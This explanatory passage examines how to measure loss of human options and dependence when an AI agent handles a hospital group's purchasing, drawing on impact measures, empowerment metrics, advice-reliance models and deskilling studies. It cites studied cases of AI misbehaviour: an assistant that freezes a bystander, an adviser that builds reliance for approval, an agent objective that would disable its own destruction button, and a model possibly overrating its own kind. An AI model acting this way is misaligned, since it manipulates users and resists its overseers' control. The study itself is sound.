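The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues that compared baselines also compared ways to measure how far the world has moved from a baseline. The simplest measure is unreachability, which depends on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. In one of the paper's toy worlds, an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box right leaves it movable, while pushing it down leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both moves therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, which leaves the box stuck.

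Relative reachability fixes this by asking about every state, not only the baseline:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, s′ₜ is the baseline, sₜ is the present state, and R(x; s) is how reachable state s is from state x. Suppose there are 10 states, all fully reachable from the baseline, and only 7 are reachable now. Reachability has fallen from 1 to 0 for three states, so the average loss is 0.3. The "max" keeps gains from cancelling losses, so the three lost states would still count in full if the agent had made some other state easier to reach.

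A reachability score can also fall with the time an option takes to reach. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, a supplier whose delivery time slips from one week to eight drops from 0.9 to 0.43, even though buying from them is still possible. Discounting by time suits purchasing, where an option usually becomes slow and expensive before it disappears.

Attainable utility, another measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested, replaces states with goals:

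d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|

𝓡 is a set of possible goals, and Vᵣ is the best achievable score on goal r. Suppose the hospital group might come to care about low prices, fast delivery or local supply. Before the agent arrived, the best achievable scores on these goals were 10, 8 and 6. Now they are 12, 8 and 2. The absolute changes are 2, 0 and 4, which average 2.

The formula also counts the improvement in price as a change. This makes sense for restraining an agent because, as Naiff and Goel note, it gives the agent a reason not to amass power. But a monitor checking on people's alternatives has no reason to penalize the system for an improvement. Counting only the losses gives 4/3, or about 1.3.

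A bigger problem with using either measure for this purpose is that both take the agent's perspective and do not measure what people can do, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. If the agent could still order from any of the eight suppliers, neither measure would show a loss, even if no human buyer had a working account with half of them.

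### Whether people's own actions matter

Empowerment measures how much someone's actions determine what happens next. The usual definition, which Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, take from Klyubin and colleagues, is

max I(actions; resulting state)

I is mutual information, the number of bits the actions reveal about the result. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If a buyer's choices lead reliably to 8 distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If only 2 outcomes remain, it is 1 bit. If a system ignores the buyer and picks the outcome itself, empowerment is 0 bits, however many different outcomes still occur.

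*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can detect a loss that reachability misses. A state may remain accessible only because someone else brings it about. Suppose a hospital department's requests no longer affect which of eight suppliers provides its saline, but it still receives saline from all eight at various times. Every outcome is still reachable, so a reachability measure would not detect the department's loss of influence.

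Yang and colleagues use "effective empowerment", which is based on people's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviour. Someone who always orders from the same supplier has zero effective empowerment, even if seven others would accept the order and the maximum is still 3 bits. For a monitor, a fall in effective empowerment can therefore mean that people have stopped using options they still have, while a fall in the maximum means that they have lost options.

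Yang and colleagues tested how often helping one person reduces another's influence. They put three simulated characters on a five-by-five grid: a user, a bystander, and an assistant that learns to help the user. Boxes block the way, and the assistant can move them. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

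Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it inferred the user's goal and worked towards it, and in 27% of the same layouts when it maximised the user's empowerment instead. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-directed assistant treats the bystander as interference and freezes it to stop the interference, while the other already expects the bystander to move around.

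The choice of baseline probably mattered too. In some layouts the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the assistant leaves the box in place because moving it would not help the user. Yang and colleagues describe this as disempowerment by omission. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident. With no assistant, the bystander would have stayed in the corner, so there would be no loss against that baseline.

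They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where maximising only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users earned significantly less reward. Nobody has a neutral way to weight one person's empowerment against another's, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

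### Designing agents to preserve people's power

Heitzig and Potham want an agent to pursue human power as its main objective. They define one person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the person's chance of attaining goal g, reduced for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. The exponent ζ, which they suggest setting to 2, rewards reliability. Two outcomes that a person can bring about for certain give 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. Four outcomes that they can each bring about only half the time give 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits. A plain count would prefer the four.

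The measure also allows for human error, so longer menus can reduce a person's power. Someone who is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one will get what they want 60% of the time with six options, and have about 1.09 bits of power. With twenty options, they will get it 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits. This person has the most power with about six options, whereas an agent that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could.

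When they add up the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham give most weight to those with least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The parameter ξ sets how strong that preference is. With ξ = 1, two departments with 3 bits each have an aggregate of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the average is still 3 but the aggregate falls to 0.91. A hospital group could use a similar measure to notice a badly supplied hospital even when a well-supplied one keeps the average up.

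This work is theoretical and has not yet been tested in experiments. A related paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), derives algorithms for calculating such a measure from a model of the world, but somebody has to supply the model. The objective also has uncomfortable implications. Heitzig and Potham calculate that an agent with this objective would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose the power that its help gives them. Dependence also needs a separate check, because the measure counts what people can do with the agent's help and could rise while they lose the ability to manage without the agent.

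Ellis and colleagues trained and tested an assistant for writing computer code. They reasoned that predictable text leaves the programmer little to choose, so the assistant should write it and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They trained it on the longest completions whose probability, according to a language model, was above a threshold. If each next token, or fragment of text, had a probability of 90% and the threshold was 50%, the completion would be six tokens long, since 0.9⁶ is 53% and 0.9⁷ is 48%.

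In one study, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a simulation where another language model played the programmer, the assistant raised the success rate on challenging problems by an average of 192% compared with a conventionally fine-tuned assistant.

These results suggest that an assistant can be more useful if it stops at the right point. They don't show that the programmers ended up with more alternatives, because preference and acceptance don't measure that. I am also less worried about equating "predictable" with "nothing to decide" in code than I would be in purchasing.

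An assistant that fills in the most predictable order without asking would choose the usual supplier, which is how people stop using the others.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates the same quantity for AI agents from their recorded runs, as a proxy for capability. With estimates for both the staff and the agent, a monitor could in principle detect influence passing from one to the other, though nobody has yet shown this for a real workplace.

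### When a system only gives advice

Suppose the agent could only recommend suppliers and a purchasing manager placed every order. The manager would be free to ignore it, and no option would have left the list. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how the manager could lose control anyway. He writes ε for the fraction of behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done without it. Reliance changes from one round to the next:

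εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades.

Oberman's disempowerment index compares what a person could have secured alone at the start with what they can expect now, judged by their original goals. It has three parts:

index = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

Displacement is the damage already done to the person's circumstances. Channel loss is how much less they can now guarantee because they follow some of the advice, assuming the advice is as bad as it could be. The credit is how much better the actual adviser does than that worst case.

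Suppose the manager, acting alone, could once have secured a result worth 100. Past advice has led the group to close some supplier accounts, so a manager acting alone from today could secure only 90, and displacement is 10. Because the manager now follows much of the advice without checking it, the worst possible adviser could push the result down to 70, which makes the channel loss 20. The actual adviser is fairly good and the manager can expect 85, so the credit is 15. The index is 10 + 20 − 15 = 15, which equals 100 − 85. A manager who looked only at results would not see that 15 of the 85 depends on the adviser continuing to behave well.

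Oberman also shows when an adviser that earns approval has an incentive to build reliance. In his example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and closes 1% of the gap between present and full reliance. Greater reliance brings more approval in every later round, and the adviser discounts approval by 5% per round. Building reliance is never worthwhile for the adviser if the relationship resets every 15 rounds, but it becomes worthwhile if the resets are 16 rounds apart. If the relationship never resets and reliance doesn't fade, the formulas imply that the adviser does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47% of the person's behaviour follows the advice.

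A check on single messages would find nothing in this model. Oberman proves that no message can shift the person's behaviour by more than the current value of ε, so every message passes a limit set at that value. But the messages also raise ε. A fixed cap on ε limits the channel loss, but the adviser may still have an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. Resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive but also discards useful memory. Neither safeguard reverses displacement, such as the closed accounts.

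The model isn't based on data from people. It leaves out anyone who uses advice to form a better plan of their own, which is often why people ask for it. It also compares the person, however much time has passed, with an unassisted version of themselves whose skills never fade.

To apply it, an organisation would have to estimate ε, and the share of recommendations that people accept is a poor guide. If the manager accepts 90% but would have chosen the same supplier 80% of the time anyway, ε is 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If the manager would have made the same choice 90% of the time, ε is 0. The organisation could estimate how often the choices would have matched anyway by asking the manager to choose suppliers for a random sample of orders before seeing the recommendations.

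### What the hospital group can measure

The group doesn't need a model of every possible state to keep track of its suppliers. It can begin by counting the qualified ones, meaning those that meet its specification and have its approval. A count treats a supplier with 1% of the orders like one with 90%, so the group also needs a measure of concentration. A common one is the sum of the squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Its inverse is the effective number of options:

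N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is supplier i's share of the orders. At the start, each of the eight suppliers has 12.5%. The squares add up to 0.125, so N is 8. After 24 months, the shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The squares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, so N is about 2.4. The group uses four suppliers, but its orders are as concentrated as if it divided them equally among 2.4.

Both figures describe what the group buys, which isn't the same as what it could buy. The four suppliers without orders may all be willing to sell tomorrow, or none of them may be. For each one, the group should therefore record how long it would take to start buying again and what that would cost. Suppose it counts a supplier as available if it can restore the account within 60 days for no more than $20,000:

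| Supplier with no orders | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 days | none | yes |
| F | 45 days | $5,000 | yes |
| G | 7 months | $80,000 | no |
| H | closed down | none possible | no |

The group has gone from eight suppliers in use to four, and from eight available to six. The two kinds of empowerment also separate these changes. If each order reliably brings saline from the chosen supplier, maximum empowerment has fallen from 3 bits to log₂ 6, or about 2.6. Effective empowerment, which depends on the actual shares, has fallen from 3 bits to 1.6, so most of the narrowing so far is disuse.

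However, a supplier that has gone a year without an order may stop being a real alternative, because it may give its capacity to another customer or let its certification for the group's specification lapse. The group should repeat the measurement rather than rely on the approved list, which could still show eight names after H has closed. A small trial order each quarter would test whether E and F can deliver, but not whether either could replace the supplier with 60% of the orders, which is a question about bottlenecks.

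The number of available suppliers is a better basis for an alarm than the effective number. If the group sets the threshold at five, the current six suppliers would not trigger the alarm. An effective number of 2.4 would still be a good reason to check the restoration times more often. The group would also have to compare the effective number with what its own staff would have produced, since they might have concentrated their orders too.

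### Are AI systems making choices more alike?

Alternatives also narrow if options that look separate give the same result. A manager who distrusts one vendor's model could consult another vendor's, but that would help little if both models recommended the same supplier for the same reasons.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims that language models produce strikingly similar open-ended writing, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, the models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters.

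Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three central results about the Artificial Hivemind. To test whether metaphors for time formed two clusters, as had been described, they plotted the metaphors, clustered them again, analysed their spectrum and had a language model label what each one compared time to. All four methods contradicted the two-cluster description.

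Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the comparison behind the wider claim, because *Artificial Hivemind* had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about tax law, whoever wrote them. They attribute much of the reported similarity to the shared prompt, although some effect remained.

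How alike models' answers seem depends on what they are compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that models' answers to the same prompt score 0.8 for similarity, answers to unrelated prompts score 0.2, and different people's answers to the same prompt score 0.7. The models' answers look very alike compared with answers to unrelated prompts, a gap of 0.6, but they score only 0.1 higher than people's answers. Only the comparison with people measures how much variety would be lost if models' answers replaced people's.

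The third dispute is over remedies. *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that changes at the time of use are inadequate and that developers need to change how they train models. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. Even firm evidence that models write alike would not show that their users choose alike, because users can edit or reject what they get. Showing that would require comparing people's choices with and without AI.

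Concern about shared algorithms predates today's language models. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Copies of one model are more likely to act together than independent agents are, as with the four agents that shared a saline reserve. If five hospital groups run the same model and it wrongly rejects a good new supplier, all five may turn that supplier away. If the supplier finds no customers, it may leave the market, and all five groups would lose an option they had never tried.

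### Where counting goes wrong

Every count depends on how someone lists the options. If the suppliers with 60% and 20% of the orders both fill their bags at one factory, the group might reasonably treat them as one. The shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, and the effective number falls from 2.4 to 1.5 although no order has changed. Adding up across products can overstate the group's alternatives. Suppose the group spends the same amount on each of eight products and buys each one from a different supplier. Its overall effective number is 8, but for any single product it is 1.

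A long list of trivial options can also hide the loss of an important one. If the agent adds five brands of gloves and drops the only backup supplier of ventilator valves, the total number of options rises by four. With relative reachability, the added gloves don't offset the lost supplier, but trivial options can still dilute the loss. In the earlier example, 3 of 10 states were lost and the reading was 0.3. If the designer had listed another 90 trivial states, all still reachable, the same loss would give a reading of 0.03.

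This kind of padding has little effect on the effective number. If ten tiny suppliers each take 0.1% of the saline orders from the largest one, the number of suppliers rises from 4 to 14, but the effective number rises only from 2.4 to 2.5. But weighting suppliers by their share of orders can understate the importance of a part like a ventilator valve, which may account for a tiny share of spending even though a patient can't do without it.

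Naiff and Goel give an extreme example of what happens without suitable weights. An AI system predicts that its actions will slightly disturb the Earth's orbit and, over a billion years, move the planets a long way. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to include some account of what people care about. For the hospital group, this means listing what it must be able to do, such as keeping ventilators running, and counting the alternatives for each separately. The group should write the list before the agent starts, so that nobody can lengthen it later to improve the reading.

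People may also have many options but little real choice between them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person who "opts" confronts a major decision and makes it their own, while one who "drifts" ends up in a future through inertia or procedure. Ji argues that an AI system can make drifting look like opting by ranking paths and presenting some as realistic or responsible. The person sees many options and feels no pressure, but the system has already influenced which ones seem worth considering. This argument concerns decisions that shape a life, such as choosing a career, and applies less to buying saline. Still, if a manager sees eight suppliers, with one marked "recommended" and seven wrongly marked "higher risk", the manager has fewer real alternatives than the list suggests.

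People's preferences may change along with their options. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an assistant which helps people act on their intentions can gradually remove choices from consideration. In their simulations, an AI that could affect people's values changed them drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Simulated learners differ greatly from hospital managers, but the result is a reason not to treat managers' satisfaction with a short list of options as proof that the narrowing was harmless.

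Some narrowing is good judgement. Once the buyer in the first example learns that B is worth 0, the buyer can drop B without losing anything. A hospital that standardises on one ventilator has fewer machines to choose from, but its nurses have only one set of controls to learn. The group can often tell such decisions from drift if it records why each supplier stopped receiving orders. If G failed a contamination test in month 9, the group should be glad to have lost it, even though restoring it would take seven months. But F may have dropped out only because its price was 1% higher for a year, without anyone deciding to give it up. Restoring that account still costs only $5,000.

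## Is dependence building?

Suppose the hospital group's purchasing staff placed 100 orders a day before the group adopted the agent, and the group places 300 a day with it. After 24 months the group switches the agent off, and the staff manage 60 a day by hand.

Output has fallen by 240 orders a day, or 80% of the 300. That is the cost of the interruption, but most of it only reflects how useful the agent was, since the staff could never have placed 200 of those orders on their own. Dependence is the loss measured against what they could do before:

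interruption cost = (300 − 60) / 300 = 80%

dependence = (100 − 60) / 100 = 40%

Either figure can change without the other. If the staff could still place 100 orders by hand, the interruption would cut output by 67% and dependence would be zero. If the agent had raised output only to 110, as in the earlier outage example, the interruption would cut it by 45% and dependence would still be 40%. A manager who sees only the drop in output during an outage therefore can't tell how much ability the staff have lost.

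A drop in output doesn't always mean that people have lost skill. Suppose the group had ten buyers before the agent, each placing 10 orders a day. If it has since cut the team to six, they would place 60 orders a day by hand without having forgotten anything, and the remedy would be to hire more buyers. Or the team may still have ten buyers, four of whom joined after the agent and never learned to buy by hand. If the six experienced buyers place 9 orders each and the newcomers 1.5 each, the total is again 60. Of the 40 missing orders, 6 are due to the experienced buyers getting rusty and 34 to the newcomers' lack of training.

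The group's needs may have grown too. If it has opened another hospital and now needs 130 orders a day, staff who could still place 100 would show no dependence by this formula but would fall 30 short. The group should report the shortfall against current needs next to the dependence figure.

Time to recover is a separate indicator, because two departments can both show 40% on the first day even if one recovers in a week and the other takes six months. Another indicator is the cost of exit, which is what the group would have to pay to stop using the agent permanently. That might be $200,000: $120,000 for temporary buyers, $60,000 to rebuild supplier records that only the agent kept up to date, and $20,000 for training. The cost of exit can rise even if the staff lose no skill, because more records end up in the agent's format every month.

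### How to run a withdrawal test

A withdrawal test measures how people or an organisation perform without the system. It relies on the record of business as usual from before the system arrived. For this test, the record should include each buyer's orders, the errors in them and how long urgent requests took. While making that record, the hospital group would also set aside some old orders of known difficulty for buyers to repeat later, because orders in two years' time may be easier or harder.

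Then the group schedules days when staff work without the agent. It should draw the dates at random and announce each one only that morning. If staff know the date a week ahead, they can clear the difficult orders first, and the test will measure how they handle a planned shutdown instead of a sudden one. The group also has to decide exactly what to withdraw. Buyers who can still see the agent's stock forecasts and supplier notes may cope well with a day's outage, but badly if the vendor goes bankrupt and they lose those too.

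Each day that staff work unaided as a test also gives them practice. A group that tests every month may find little dependence because the tests prevent it, which is good for the group but doesn't show what happens to staff who never practise. Testing half the staff every month and the other half only after 24 months would measure dependence both with and without regular practice.

The test also needs a comparison group, for the same reason as in the staggered introduction. Suppose new safety paperwork has cut output at similar hospitals that still buy by hand from 100 orders a day to 90. Then the agent accounts for only 30 of the 40 lost orders.

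Finally, the agent has to stay off long enough for the group to see whether staff recover. Suppose they average 60 orders a day in the first week, then 75, 90 and finally 100, their old level. Over those four five-day weeks, they handle 375 fewer orders than they would have at that level. The average for the whole month is about 81 a day, which would put dependence at 19%, compared with 40% in the first week, so the group should report each week separately. It should also set a stopping rule beforehand, such as switching the agent back on if any urgent order is still waiting at noon.

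### Doctors who worked with and without AI

Much of the evidence on whether skilled professionals lose ability comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

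Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The software then switched itself on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that they had expected a small effect at most.

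The formula above gives a dependence of 6.0/28.4, or 21%. But the rate with AI was only 25.3%, so detection without it was 2.9 points, or 11%, lower. This is the reverse of the hospital example, because the doctors did worse with the software than before it arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. An earlier randomised trial found that the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may overstate the benefit, because exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided work. Alternatively, something else may have reduced detection in the second period, both with and without AI.

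Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was largest at the two centres that began with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. A centre that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these causes, but the study had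 none.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. The study followed one centre for three years, with the software in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies after matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection held steady among doctors who started with low rates and improved among those who started with high ones. The study covered 53 endoscopists and was not randomised, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that developers of the software were on the research team. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

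The closest thing to a full withdrawal test is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

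| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. The inexperienced group was also gaining experience throughout, which might have hidden a loss of skill.

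The Polish and Norwegian studies disagree even though they share an author, Yuichi Mori. Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss that faded once the AI was gone could appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. The Norwegian results are averages over a whole phase, so they could hide a bad first week, as the monthly average does in the purchasing example.

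The results also conflict less than their headlines suggest. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2 for the experienced Norwegian doctors, and from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6 in the Polish study. If we ignore the difference between the two measures, a true fall of 2 to 5 points would fit both.

These studies did not test what would happen to the purchasing staff, who may get no practice for two years because the agent does the whole job. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and watches the screen, and the doctors in the Polish study went on doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. The purchasing staff's skills therefore seem more likely to erode.

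### People who never learn the skill

The four newcomers on the purchasing team never had the ability, so they didn't lose it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical education paper that calls this "never-skilling". Comparing such people with their own past would show no loss, so researchers compare them with others who learned without AI.

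*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested school pupils without ChatGPT after they had practised maths with it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results from the 2024 version of the paper. Pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those working alone, but scored 17% worse on the test without it. A third group, whose version gave hints and withheld the answers, solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as pupils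 who had worked alone.

A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have concluded that both versions were helping pupils learn. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the researchers' business school, reports that pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, even the high achievers. Asking purchasing staff whether they could still manage by hand is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

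The tutoring version prevented the loss but did not raise test scores, even though pupils solved more problems. This suggests that the hospital group's new buyers might keep more skill if the agent asked them to propose a supplier before showing its own choice, instead of simply ordering. Nobody has tested this in purchasing.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same effect in adults over a much shorter time. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In each, they gave a randomly chosen group an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 that already had the solution to every problem. After 5 to 12 problems they removed the assistant without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

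| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a weak participant with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment chose participants by a pretest without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

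How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, though, so this comparison is not randomised. Those who asked for answers had similar pretest scores to the others but may have cared less about the task.

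Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. But skipping was easy in this setting, because pay didn't depend on correct answers and participants knew there was no penalty for wrong ones. A buyer with an operating theatre waiting has a stronger reason to keep trying. The control group had also just practised on the same kind of problem, which may explain part of the gap. The exposure lasted minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would fade by the next day or grow over months of use. Liu and colleagues do cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), which found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

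### What records of use can't show

An organisation that has never run a withdrawal test will still have records of how much work it delegates. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

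This is a very fast rise in delegation, but it doesn't measure dependence. Suppose a laboratory's researchers led 100 projects in February. If they still lead 100 in August and Claude leads another 35, Claude's share is 26% (35 of 135), and people are leading as much work as before. Claude's share would also be 26% if the total had stayed at 100 and people now led only 74, whether or not they could still lead the other 26. To measure dependence, the laboratory would have to give researchers a random sample of the projects that Claude now leads and see how well they do without it. It would also want people to check some of the ratings, since a model might overrate the contribution of models like itself.

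Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue about whole societies in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The hospital group could check whether it still has each of these. It might find that its staff are slow at buying by hand, but that a manager can overrule the agent and a temporary agency can supply buyers within a week.

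Chatbot conversations provide more detail than a figure for the share of work delegated. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations that reported a modest rise in signs of reliance, drew its main sample from 1.5 million consumer conversations. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The team used Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, to rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user in three ways: giving the user false beliefs about reality, making a moral judgement on the user's behalf, or taking over a decision or action that should express the user's own values.

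Severe cases were uncommon. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the study treats as making harm more likely. The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health.

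The study tracked change over time in a separate set of rated conversations, where the share with moderate or severe potential also rose, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the study does not attribute the rise to them. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general, so satisfaction is no better a guide here than it was with the school pupils.

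Privacy restrictions limited the study to single conversations, so it could miss dependence that builds up gradually. For example, it could not have linked the conversations of the person in Li and colleagues' scenario, who keeps bringing a quarrel to an assistant.

Even a long conversation leaves out much of what we would need to judge whether a user is dependent. In one pattern the researchers found, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to more than 100 exchanges, and appeared to send them almost unchanged. These users may be unable to write to a partner without help, or they may be able to but prefer not to. The log doesn't show how they wrote before they had Claude, whether they have friends to ask, or what they would do without it. Some users came back and said they regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me", which is evidence of harm, but only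 from those who returned.

Outages and bans show what people do without the system. But a fall in investors' trading during a ChatGPT outage, for instance, shows only the effect of the interruption, and would look the same whether the investors had forgotten how to analyse a company or preferred to wait an hour. Italy's ban came about four months after ChatGPT's launch, which left little time for anyone to lose a skill. To estimate dependence from an outage, researchers would need to know how the same people performed before they adopted the tool.

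### Skills that people are right to give up

People stop practising skills they no longer need, and they are often right to. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. The study does not count this as disempowerment, because it applies that term only when the lost skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. Most hospital staff would be glad to stop comparing eight price lists for gloves. On this view, a dependence reading of 40% could simply mean that buyers have spent two years on more useful work.

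This objection defeats any rule that treats every loss of unaided skill as harm, but it depends on the new arrangement being better than the old one. The hospital group meets that condition, since it now places 300 orders a day instead of 100. The Polish colonoscopy data show no such improvement. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. If those figures reflect the software's effect, patients gained nothing to offset the doctors' loss of skill.

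The system also has to be available when people need it, or its failure has to do little harm. Suppose each of the ten buyers needs one day a month to stay in practice, at $300 a day, or $36,000 a year in total. A week without the agent would cost the group $1 million in emergency purchases and cancelled operations if nobody could buy by hand, and $200,000 if the buyers had stayed in practice. Practice therefore saves $800,000 each time the agent fails for a week, so it is worth paying for only if the chance of such a failure is above 4.5% a year. Counting harm to patients would lower that threshold, perhaps by a lot.

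The group doesn't need to preserve every skill to have a fallback. If 50 of the 300 daily orders can't wait until the next day, staff who place 60 by hand could cover all of them, despite a dependence reading of 40%. They could also place 60 orders and still fail, if only 42 of those were urgent and the other 18 were for printer paper. So the test should count urgent orders separately. Covering them requires staff to:

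- notice that the agent has failed or is ordering the wrong things;
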